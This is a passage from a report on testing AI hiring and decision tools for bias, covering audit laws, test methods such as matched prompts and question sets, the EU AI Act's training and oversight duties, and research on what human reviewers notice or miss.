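Nearly 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group in each of those positions, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have succeeded. The Asian total is larger because far more Asian people applied. Grouping the positions into broad occupations hid most of the adverse impact again. Only architecture and engineering still had a ratio below 0.8, for both Black and Asian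 applicants.

The figures probably understate the number of people affected, since they leave out applicants of unknown race and positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave their race. Finding no significant gap for a small position is also weak evidence that the system treats groups equally there. With 15 applicants in each group and about half of them recommended, the gap in recommendation rates would have to reach roughly 36 percentage points to be statistically significant.

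The gaps alone do not prove that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They also had data from only one vendor, whose games may give different results from CV screening.

### Combinations of groups

A tool can recommend men and women at the same rate, and two ethnic groups at the same rate, yet still disadvantage people of a particular sex and ethnicity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply from each of two ethnic groups, and the tool recommends 60 men and 40 women from group A, and 40 men and 60 women from group B. The rate is 50% for each sex and each ethnic group, but women from group A and men from group B are two thirds as likely to be recommended as the other applicants.

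In the pymetrics data, very few positions had adverse impact when applicants were divided by sex alone (17 against women and one against men). When Bommasani and colleagues divided applicants by both race and sex, 8.5% of the positions they could test had adverse impact against Black women, and 43.8% of Black women's applications went to those positions. For Black men, the figures were 9.7% and 35.4%.

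Splitting people into more groups tends to lower the ratios. Each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate, and the highest of eight rates will usually be higher than the highest of four, partly by chance. A tester should report the number of people in each group and treat a low ratio in a tiny group as a reason to collect more data.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Testing each position separately still misses the harm to people who are rejected everywhere they apply, which appears only when each person's applications are tracked across employers. Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the share would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more exact comparison, using the rejection rates of the positions people applied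 to. They found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected for all their positions than chance would produce.

One reason is that 42 models were used for positions at more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one employer would automatically be rejected by another that used the same model. Pymetrics also reused applicants' game results for 330 days, so even different models scored the same results. The researchers ran the same analysis on an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The number of applicants rejected everywhere in that experiment was about what independent decisions would produce.

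The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 models, and got results for 939 people. Even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 of the models. But when the simulation limited people to models for the kinds of position they had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

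The paper found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected by all ten, but that is only about 20 of 522 applicants. The result for four applications is more reliable because 35,712 people applied to exactly four. Some of the people rejected everywhere may also have been unsuited to the work, which the researchers could not check. An individual employer cannot run this test because only the vendor has the results from its other clients.

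### New York City's audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring and promotion tools. An independent auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

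The law is useful because it requires auditors to test combinations and makes the figures public. But its rules let auditors combine data from several employers, and the official worked example does so. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the example also appears to merge all positions. An auditor who did the same with the two jobs described earlier would report a disadvantage for group A and miss the one for group B. Pymetrics' data would have passed such an audit by race.

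The worked example also shows how much one decision can change a small group's ratio. The only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, and the tool selected 7 of the 17. One more selection would raise their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. Under the rules, an auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. The summary must still give the reason, the number of applicants and their selection rate, which lets a reader work out the missing ratio.

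Many tools fall outside the law. It applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The employer in the CV example could argue that its recruiters read every application and that the recommendation is just one of several factors. Bommasani and colleagues cite research which found that the law has had less effect because employers can judge for themselves whether it covers them. The required categories also leave out age and disability.

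JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that the city's guidance does not require employers to act on an audit's outcome, so an employer can publish a poor result and do nothing. That could still be unwise, because the state's human rights law now expressly prohibits disparate impact in employment, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update January 2026* (2026). A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant bring a disparate impact claim.

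The rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists several changes to the city's consumer protection rules planned up to June 2027, but none to the section on hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own workforce but does not change the audit requirements. For now, an employer that wants to know about each job has to ask its auditor for more than the law requires.

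### Testing again in live use

A tool that passes fairness tests on old data can still fail on new applicants. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe an example in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that officials should investigate. Its developers left out nationality and gender, but tests on past cases showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers then changed how much weight each training example carried, and the gap shrank.

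In 2023 Amsterdam piloted the repaired model on real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the model. The repair had balanced the errors in one set of old files, but different people applied during the pilot. Chance may also have contributed, because a short pilot wrongly flags few people in each group. The city found the problem only because it measured the errors again before putting the model into general use.

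An employer can set in advance a date for the next test and the gap that would make it pause the tool. It should also repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model or somebody changes the cut-off. Each time, rates are worth calculating for both the tool's recommendations and the decisions recruiters make after reviewing them. If the gap is 12 points in both, the reviewers are not reducing it. Bommasani and colleagues could not make this comparison because they had no record of whom the employers hired.

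### Matched prompts for text and images

A tester can check a chatbot for bias by writing two prompts that are identical except for a name, a dialect or a stated group, and comparing the answers. The prompts should come from staff's real work, such as summarising an application or drafting a reference. The tester needs many pairs because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 55% requires about 1,560 answers per group, while a difference between 50% and 60% requires about 390. Whoever rates the answers should not know which version of the prompt produced them.

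Testing with dialect can reveal a bias that direct questions miss. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, some of them with the same meaning. They asked the models to describe the writer, without mentioning race. The models linked the African American English texts with much more negative traits than the others. When asked directly about Black people, the models gave far more positive answers.

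The difference also affected the models' decisions. They assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When choosing between life imprisonment and death, they sentenced 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second to death. Preference tuning made the models' direct statements about Black people more positive but did not clearly reduce the bias against the dialect. This supports the earlier suspicion that tuning can remove offensive statements without removing the associations behind them.

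The models date from 2023 or earlier, and no court decides cases this way, so the percentages do not estimate real harm. But they are a reason for an employer to test a system with cover letters written in different dialects, as well as with CVs under different names.

A matched pair often differs in more than the tester intended. A name can suggest age and social class as well as ethnicity, and a dialect can make a text seem informal. It helps to use many names for each group and to add a version in informal standard English. A system can also pass a test and still be biased. Alexander and colleagues found differences in everyday choices that a test of hiring prompts would have missed. Ordinary details in a prompt can also bring back a bias that did not appear with a simpler version.

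For an image generator, the tester can leave the group out of the prompt and see whom the system draws. A few hundred pictures of "a financial manager" are enough to estimate the share that show women. At least two people should label the pictures independently, because they are guessing each person's group from appearance. The tester must also decide what to compare the share with, because the data can't be used to determine what the share should be, as with the image search for "CEO".

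### Association tests

Psychologists time how quickly people sort words into pairs to measure associations that those people may not admit to. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea for chatbots in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They gave a model a list of words about home and work and two names that suggested different groups, such as Julia and Ben, then asked it to put one of the names next to each word.

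The score is the share of Julia's words that are about home, plus the share of Ben's words that are about work, minus 1. If each name receives seven words and six of the seven fit the stereotype, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.71. A model that mixed the words evenly would score 0, and one that completely reversed the stereotype would score −1.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models that developers had tuned to avoid harmful answers, using 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found widespread bias that matched familiar stereotypes, even though such models generally reject those stereotypes when someone states them openly. To find out whether this bias affected decisions, they also had models choose between two people. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to suggest people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with White-sounding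 names for supervisory posts.

Chatbots showed more bias when choosing between two people than when judging each person alone. A chatbot that gives Julia and Ben the same rating may still put Ben first when it has to rank them, so an employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants should test its rankings.

The forced choice is also the main weakness of the method. A model that has to put a name beside "wedding" will choose one even if it would never bring gender into an ordinary answer about weddings. A high score is a reason to test the related decisions, but it is poor evidence that they are unfair. A low score on one list of words is weak evidence about other stereotypes.

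### Question sets

Question sets are quicker to run and let developers compare models. BBQ, published by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, is widely used. One of its questions describes a grandfather and a grandson trying to book a taxi with an app and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The short version gives too little information to tell, so the right answer is that nobody can know. A longer version adds a sentence that gives the answer, which may match or contradict the stereotype. The set covers nine characteristics, including age, disability, religion and ethnicity.

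In the longer versions, the bias score is twice the share of stereotyped answers among all answers that name a person, minus one. If 60 of 100 such answers fit the stereotype, the score is 0.2. For the ambiguous questions, the researchers multiply this figure by the share of questions the model got wrong.

That multiplication can make a strong tendency look negligible. A model that correctly answers "unknown" to 95% of the ambiguous questions, but gives the stereotyped answer to all the rest, has a bias score of 0.05. A model can also score well on ambiguous questions by answering "unknown" too often, which lowers its accuracy on the questions that have a definite answer. A deployer needs both accuracy figures along with the bias score.

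Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported BBQ results in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that developers publish with new models. The 2025 cards for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 report accuracy above 90% on the ambiguous questions, which leaves little room to tell good models from better ones. The questions have also been public for years, so a model may have seen them or similar ones during training. Most importantly, BBQ tests whether a model jumps to a conclusion about somebody in a short story, so a deployer can't tell from a good score how the model will rank its applicants.

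### Simulated decisions by agents

AI agents make many small choices on a person's behalf, such as whether to book by phone or online. Alexander and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in everyday situations taken from a US survey of how people spend their time. They compared groups of 20 characters with different names, backgrounds and personalities. All the characters faced the same two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The researchers measured the difference between groups as the gap between the highest and lowest share of a group that chose a given option.

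The 506 cases came from all 17 areas of daily life in the survey. Only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. Non-binary characters repeatedly chose the more private option. In almost half the cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice, although their personalities differed. A simulation that shows a group as this uniform could mislead anyone who uses it to plan a public service.

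Some of these choices seem harmless one at a time but could do harm together. The researchers suggest that an agent using formal channels less often for Native American users might phone a clinic instead of booking online and text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate. The user would then have fewer records to support a later complaint or refund request.

Some of the cases may be due to chance, because the researchers rewrote scenarios that showed no difference and tested them again. They started from 804 combinations of an activity and a characteristic, and each could have up to three further attempts. At the usual 5% threshold, a model with no bias could have produced roughly 150 apparent cases by chance. The researchers found 506, and repeat runs with other models also make chance a weak explanation for most of them. When 306 of the cases were run on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max,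 the groups' choices fell in the same order in 92.8% and 94.1% of them, respectively.

The test may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. It gave the model each character's race, gender or politics, whereas a real assistant may have only a name and a history of past requests. It may also miss biases that emerge over a long task, because each character made a single choice between two options. A company that plans to use an agent can adapt the method by giving the agent complete tasks, varying the customer details it would have in actual use, and comparing what it books, buys and writes.

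The company then has to decide which differences to investigate first. In the survey by Alexander and colleagues, participants who saw the same pair of cases picked the same one for review only 52.9% of the time. A larger gap between groups did not reliably make participants more concerned about cases involving race or gender. They prioritized decisions with serious consequences and cases in which a whole group had acted alike.

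## What laws and guidance expect staff training to achieve

Between tests, an employer depends on the people who use the tool every day, and several governments now expect employers to train those staff. In the EU, this duty comes from Article 4 of the AI Act. Lawmakers rewrote the article in July 2026, so older guides describe a stricter rule than the one in force.

### The duty to support AI literacy

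From 2 February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

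The duty still covers contractors and anyone else who uses a system on the organisation's behalf. The organisation must still consider what these people already know, where they will use the system, and on whom. The last point is the closest the article comes to mentioning bias. An employer that thinks seriously about the applicants its tool will score should ask whether the tool treats them equally, but the article does not state this explicitly, and a general course on how chatbots work might satisfy it.

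The old wording was not a guarantee either, since it required only an organisation's best efforts. The main loss is the word "sufficient", which let an inspector ask what recruiters needed to know for their work and whether they knew it. Now the inspector can ask what the employer did to help them learn. An employer whose staff learned nothing from a course is in a much better position than before, unless it finds out that the course failed and keeps using it.

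The penalties for breaching Article 4 are also weaker than those for the rules on high-risk systems. The AI Act sets EU-wide fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for deployers that breach Article 26, which covers oversight, but each member state decides the penalties for an ordinary employer that breaches Article 4. The 2026 amendment is stricter on some technology companies. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can fine the company for breaching any provision that applies to it.

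### How the German regulator reads it

The Bundesnetzagentur suggests three steps. An organisation first identifies who works with AI, which systems they use, for what purpose and with what risks. It then designs measures to suit those people and uses, and sets goals and responsibilities. Finally, it records what it did, checks whether the measures met their goals, and offers refresher training when the systems or their uses change.

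For the employer with the CV-screening tool, the first step would cover the ten recruiters and any agency staff who help them sort applications. In the second, the employer would consider that it bought the tool, that the tool affects people's chances of a job, and that the recruiters know a lot about hiring but perhaps little about statistics. In the third, it would record what the training covered, how long it lasted and who took part.

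The employer does not need a standard course, an outside certificate or an AI officer. The Bundesnetzagentur still recommends keeping good records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. The softer wording therefore gives an employer limited protection if a rejected applicant sues and asks what the recruiters knew about the tool.

A weak goal can make the third step almost useless. If the goal is for every recruiter to finish an online module, the attendance list will show success even if no recruiter can recognise a biased recommendation.

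### Oversight of high-risk systems

Two other articles deal more directly with reviewers, but only for high-risk systems. Article 14 is mostly addressed to the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The text that Osborne Clarke reproduces lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
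- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The item on automation bias requires only that reviewers be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system. A recruiter can know about this tendency and still follow a bad recommendation. The list also doesn't mention differences between groups. A provider could argue that "anomalies" covers them, but recommending too few people from group B is not anomalous for a tool that has always done so.

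Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe the system's known risks to fundamental rights and, when appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups. An employer can use this information in its training. For example, recruiters who learn that the tool tends to miss good applicants with foreign certificates can watch for that error.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", give them the support they need, and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Unlike Article 4, Article 26 sets a standard for the individual reviewer, since someone who lacks the necessary competence should not have the job, but it gives no method for measuring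 competence.

An additional rule for face recognition and other remote biometric identification requires at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority to each confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

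These high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, many tools may fall outside the rules. If a provider first sold a high-risk system before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. An employer who buys a CV tool in 2028 that first went on sale in 2026 could therefore have no duties under Article 26 until the provider redesigns it. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Software changes often, so many tools will probably lose the exemption, but nobody is required to redesign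 a tool to bring it under the rules.

### Human involvement in the United Kingdom

British data protection law puts extra safeguards on significant decisions that a machine makes alone, such as automatic rejection for a job. The current rules date from 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). A decision counts as made by a machine alone if no person had any "meaningful" involvement in it, and whether a reviewer's involvement is meaningful depends partly on their training.

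According to the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), reviewers should look at a decision early enough to change it, have the discretion and authority to do so, and take the relevant facts into account. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. These expectations apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

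An employer's decisions may count as automated if its recruiters are untrained, even though leaving them untrained breaks no rule on training. If the decisions do count as automated, the employer must tell applicants about them, let applicants respond and contest the result, and provide a human review on request. This gives employers a practical reason to train recruiters properly, though they can also choose to automate the decisions and provide these safeguards.

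According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers that the regulator asked about their recruitment tools thought the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. But the evidence suggested that managers often did not review the low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every score but concentrated on candidates marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

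In the CV example, the tool marks 548 of the 1,000 applicants "do not recommend", including 84 who are qualified. A recruiter who has the same habit and only glances at those applications will miss nearly all of the 84.

The guidance is not final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes the final guidance as forthcoming.

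### North American rules for public bodies

In the United States, the main federal instrument is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to federal agencies, not private employers. Under the memorandum, an AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must give the operators of these systems enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output and act on it, and the training should be specific to the system. Under the 2024 memorandum that it replaced, agencies also had to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it. Federal reviewers' training may therefore cover their particular tool in more depth than European office workers' training does, but agencies may have less reason to include bias.

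Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, requires more training for systems with a higher impact. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. At the lowest level the directive requires no training, and at the second the department must provide documentation on how the system works. At the third level, staff must complete training courses. At the highest, they must repeat the training regularly, and the department needs a way to verify that they completed it. A person must make the final decision at the two upper levels. The scale is easy to apply, and it requires less of a department that sorts routine letters than of one that decides who may stay in the country. But verifying that staff completed the training does not show that they can spot a mistake.

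A court settlement in Detroit is more specific about what staff should learn. In January 2020, the city's police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft from a watch shop after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred security picture. Williams sued, and the June 2024 settlement requires the police department to train officers in the risks of face recognition, including that it misidentifies people of colour more often.

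The settlement requires training, but it also sets rules that officers must follow regardless of what they learned. Police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition result. They also may not put someone in a photo line-up based on a match unless other evidence links that person to the crime. Without this restriction, a witness could pick out a lookalike and seem to confirm the match. The department also had to audit its cases since 2017 in which it used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

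### What courses teach about bias

The Bundesnetzagentur's outline of possible course content has three stages. Staff first learn the basics of data and AI, including machine learning, language models and general opportunities and risks. They then learn about the organisation's role, the technology it uses, and that technology's specific risks and legal classification. The third stage is training for particular roles, with a technical, legal or ethical focus. Bias would fit under "risks" or "ethical aspects", but the outline does not mention it, so an employer could cover all three stages without teaching anything about bias.

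Introductory courses usually explain bias briefly, as a problem in the data. Elements of AI, a free online course from the University of Helsinki and the company MinnaLearn, covers it in the final chapter, among the social effects of AI. It explains that systems that help make decisions about jobs or loans can discriminate, largely because they learn from data that reflect human prejudice.

Google's Machine Learning Crash Course, meant for people who build models, goes much further. Its fairness module names several kinds of bias, including historical bias, selection bias and automation bias, and shows how to look for gaps in a dataset. It then uses admissions at an imaginary university to compare demographic parity, equality of opportunity and counterfactual fairness.

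Either course would help a recruiter understand why a tool that learned from past hiring might disadvantage women, but neither has learners practise the reviewer's daily task of checking applications against the tool's recommendations and finding its mistakes. Someone could answer every question on historical bias correctly and still miss a CV that the tool wrongly rejected.

### From learning to outcomes

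All these rules assume that training leads to fairer decisions, which takes five links. Staff have to learn about bias, notice it in an output, judge correctly whether it is unfair, and have both the power and the will to act. Their action then has to change what happens to the people affected. The rules cover these links unevenly:

| Link | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Staff learn about bias | Article 4 supports learning about AI and its risks in general. The Detroit settlement names racial differences in errors. |
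| They notice it | Article 14 requires a design that lets people detect anomalies. The UK draft expects a person to look at every decision. |
| They judge it correctly | Article 14 requires that people can interpret the output, and Article 26 requires competence. Neither sets a test. |
| They have the power and will to act | Articles 14 and 26 and the UK draft cover the power to overrule. Only the "support" in Article 26 comes near the will to do so. |
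| Outcomes change | Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system. None of the rules specifically requires them to check whether decisions are fairer after review than before. |

Staff's willingness to overrule an AI tool needs more attention than it gets. A recruiter may have full authority to do so, but also have 100 applications to finish by Friday and a manager who asks for a written reason each time, while following the recommendation takes one click. The manager in the ICO's case study had learned the right procedure and had the power to follow it, but still skipped the candidates marked red.

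Weakness in one link limits what the others can achieve. In an invented example, a biased tool wrongly rejects 100 people from group B, and recruiters who have learned about bias handle 90 of the applications. They notice something wrong in 30% of those, correctly judge 70% of the ones they notice, and act on 60% of the ones they judge correctly. Only about 11 of the 100 rejections are corrected. If a better course reached every recruiter, the number would rise to about 13. If the recruiters noticed twice as many of the errors instead, it would rise to about 23. An employer can therefore improve its course a good deal and see almost no effect on its decisions.

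Noticing bias is also the step that the rules are least suited to. They mostly describe a person checking one output at a time, which seldom reveals bias against a group. Article 26's duty to monitor the system could fill this gap if deployers take it to include comparing selection rates between groups. But Article 26 does not explicitly require this, and Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require it.

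### Arguments over the softer duty

In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union argues that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy does not suit every organisation and burdens smaller companies in particular. That seems fair for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus. The old article allowed for context, but the baker could not tell from it when the staff had learned enough, and a cautious baker might have paid for certificates. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and both the Commission and the member states must support organisations' efforts.

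In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus, a German provider of free online courses, welcomes the change as pragmatic and is pleased that the duty survived at all. It has an obvious interest in companies having to train their staff, but its courses also show that a small firm can meet at least part of the duty at little cost, which rather weakens the argument about the burden. The preamble mentions data on compliance costs but gives no figures.

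The best argument against the change is that it gives employers less reason to check what their staff can do after training. The law used to require a sufficient level of AI literacy. Employers can now comply without checking, and those that do not check are unlikely to discover that their recruiters miss most of the tool's mistakes. The preamble says that AI literacy should be a priority regardless of legal obligations, but employers that do only what the law requires are the most likely to neglect it.

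Article 26 will not apply until December 2027, and possibly much later for older tools. Until then, an employer that uses AI to screen applicants has only the softer duty in Article 4 under the AI Act, so defenders of the change cannot yet rely on Article 26 to require competence where mistakes do the most harm. Article 26 also won't cover most of the stereotyping that ordinary office software can produce. A marketing team whose image generator draws every engineer as a man is probably not using a high-risk system, so only Article 4 applies.

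For catching bias, the rewording of Article 4 probably matters less than the delay to Article 26. Article 4's earlier standard, a "sufficient level of AI literacy", described what people know, so an employer could have met it with recruiters who passed a quiz and then approved whatever the tool recommended. Article 26 at least requires that reviewers have the authority and support to disagree with the tool.

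## What reviewers notice and what they miss

Even a reviewer with the competence and authority that Article 26 requires can act only on what the files show. In the CV-screening example, the tool recommends 50% of group A and 38% of group B. A recruiter would need to see about 268 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 20 applications a day, half from each group, that would take about 27 working days, and the recruiter would have to record every applicant's group and every recommendation correctly.

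The number comes from the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cases needed per group, p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p is their average (0.44). The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps take many more cases to detect. At the same pace, telling 50% from 45% would take 156 working days.

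Each of the ten recruiters in the example has far less data, only about 100 applications. Even with a perfect tally, a single recruiter would have only about a 20% chance of finding a statistically significant gap, and roughly one of the ten would see group B do at least as well as group A. Combining all ten tallies would raise the chance of detection to about 96%.

### What one case can reveal

Reviewers can recognize some bias from a single output, such as a chatbot's summary of an application that contains a slur or states that women are too emotional to manage people. Other biased outputs look ordinary when read one at a time.

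| Output | What one case reveals | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A slur or an openly stated stereotype | The bias itself | Only the willingness to object |
| A high fraud score based mainly on nationality | An irrelevant reason | A display of the reasons behind the score |
| A strong CV marked "do not recommend" | A probable mistake | Similar CVs from other groups, for comparison |
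| A chatbot-written CV that makes a woman a year or two too young | Nothing | The average over many CVs |
| A recommendation rate of 38% instead of 50% | Nothing | About 268 cases from each group |

Reviewers can weaken a pattern without noticing it, though. Suppose the tool misses 20% of the suitable applicants in group A and 44% of those in group B. If recruiters spot and reverse half of these mistakes in each group, the shares fall to 10% and 22%. The gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to 12, even if nobody notices that group B was worse off. But this depends on the recruiters recognising talent equally well in both groups. If they share the prejudice that skewed the tool's training data, they may correct mostly the mistakes about group A and widen the gap.

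People do not always object even to an open stereotype. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) recruited 122 Spanish speakers and asked most of them to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with statements about men and women. Half of the statements were stereotypes that Google's autocomplete had suggested, such as "men suppress their feelings". The other half were accurate statements that people had written, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power.

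The median rating was 4 for the accurate statements and 3, or neutral, for the stereotypes. Among the 58 people who rated statements both with and without a notice that some came from AI, the median for the stereotypes was 3 both times. A neutral rating may mean only that someone was unsure whether, for example, men suppress their feelings, and nobody had asked the participants to look for bias. But a reviewer who is just as neutral about a stereotype in a chatbot's summary will let it through.

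### Patterns shown all at once

People might do better if they could see the whole pattern. Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested this in three online experiments with 769 laypeople, described in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025). They built 12 versions of a prototype that reads emotions from faces, and showed participants pictures from its training data. In one version, the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black. In another, all the faces were white. They then asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

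Most participants noticed no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, the Black participants were more likely to see a problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

People did notice bias when the system performed badly, for example by misreading Black faces while reading white ones correctly. They could check those answers themselves, because anyone can see whether a face is smiling. A recruiter can't check a rejection this way, because a CV doesn't show how well the applicant would have done the job. The participants were also not trained reviewers, so the experiments are evidence of what untrained staff overlook, but not of how much people could learn to notice.

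A summary of a system's output seems easier to interpret than a sample of its training data. In an experiment reported in *GLEaN* (2026), people saw an image generator's output summarized either as portraits or as tables. Both groups detected substantial bias, reporting, for example, that the generator gave darker skin to people in criminal and vulnerable roles. Their average rating of trust in AI outputs fell from 3.64 to 3.13.

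Figures for each group also help reviewers to a limited extent. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard with four fairness measures for a system that suggests vacancies. The data were invented and contained deliberate biases. Each participant chose a characteristic, such as age or gender, and named the group they thought the system disadvantaged most.

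Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. HR employees did no better than job seekers, and those with more years in HR did no better than those with fewer. Only time spent on the task significantly predicted success.

Participants could find the worst-off group without understanding the measures, because the dashboard displayed it prominently. Their median score on a test of understanding was 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Their confidence correlated more strongly with how familiar they already felt with fairness measures (0.51) than with how well they understood the tool (0.26). The study was a single online session with nothing at stake, and people may improve with practice. But an employer shouldn't assume that a confident HR manager has read such a dashboard correctly.

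### Following a machine's advice

Reviewers also have to depart from the recommendation when it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of omission, people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, they act on wrong advice despite evidence against it. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and disregard a system's advice even when it is good.

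The rate of automation bias varies widely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate of about 7% in an experiment with pathologists' work. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, although there were too few to test this reliably. It did seem to make them more severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Employers that require a written reason whenever a recruiter overrules the tool may therefore discourage recruiters from correcting it.

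A good system can also make people careless. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua on what he called "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when given a better one.

General suspicion of AI does not fix poor reviewing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy West Point with the general public on an identification task. The cadets were less likely to abandon their own answer for incorrect AI advice, but no more likely to accept correct advice. A course that only teaches recruiters to distrust the tool could have the same result, leading them to reject good recommendations along with bad ones.

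Consistently skewed advice may be especially hard to judge. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose invented patients with help from two models, one of them trained on data with too many dengue cases. The skewed model made it harder for people to tell when to rely on the advice and reinforced their tendency to overlook how rare dengue is. With the balanced model, they got better at judging the advice over time. The sample was small and the bias concerned diseases rather than groups of people, but a tool that consistently rejects one group might affect recruiters in a similar way.

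### Racially biased hiring advice

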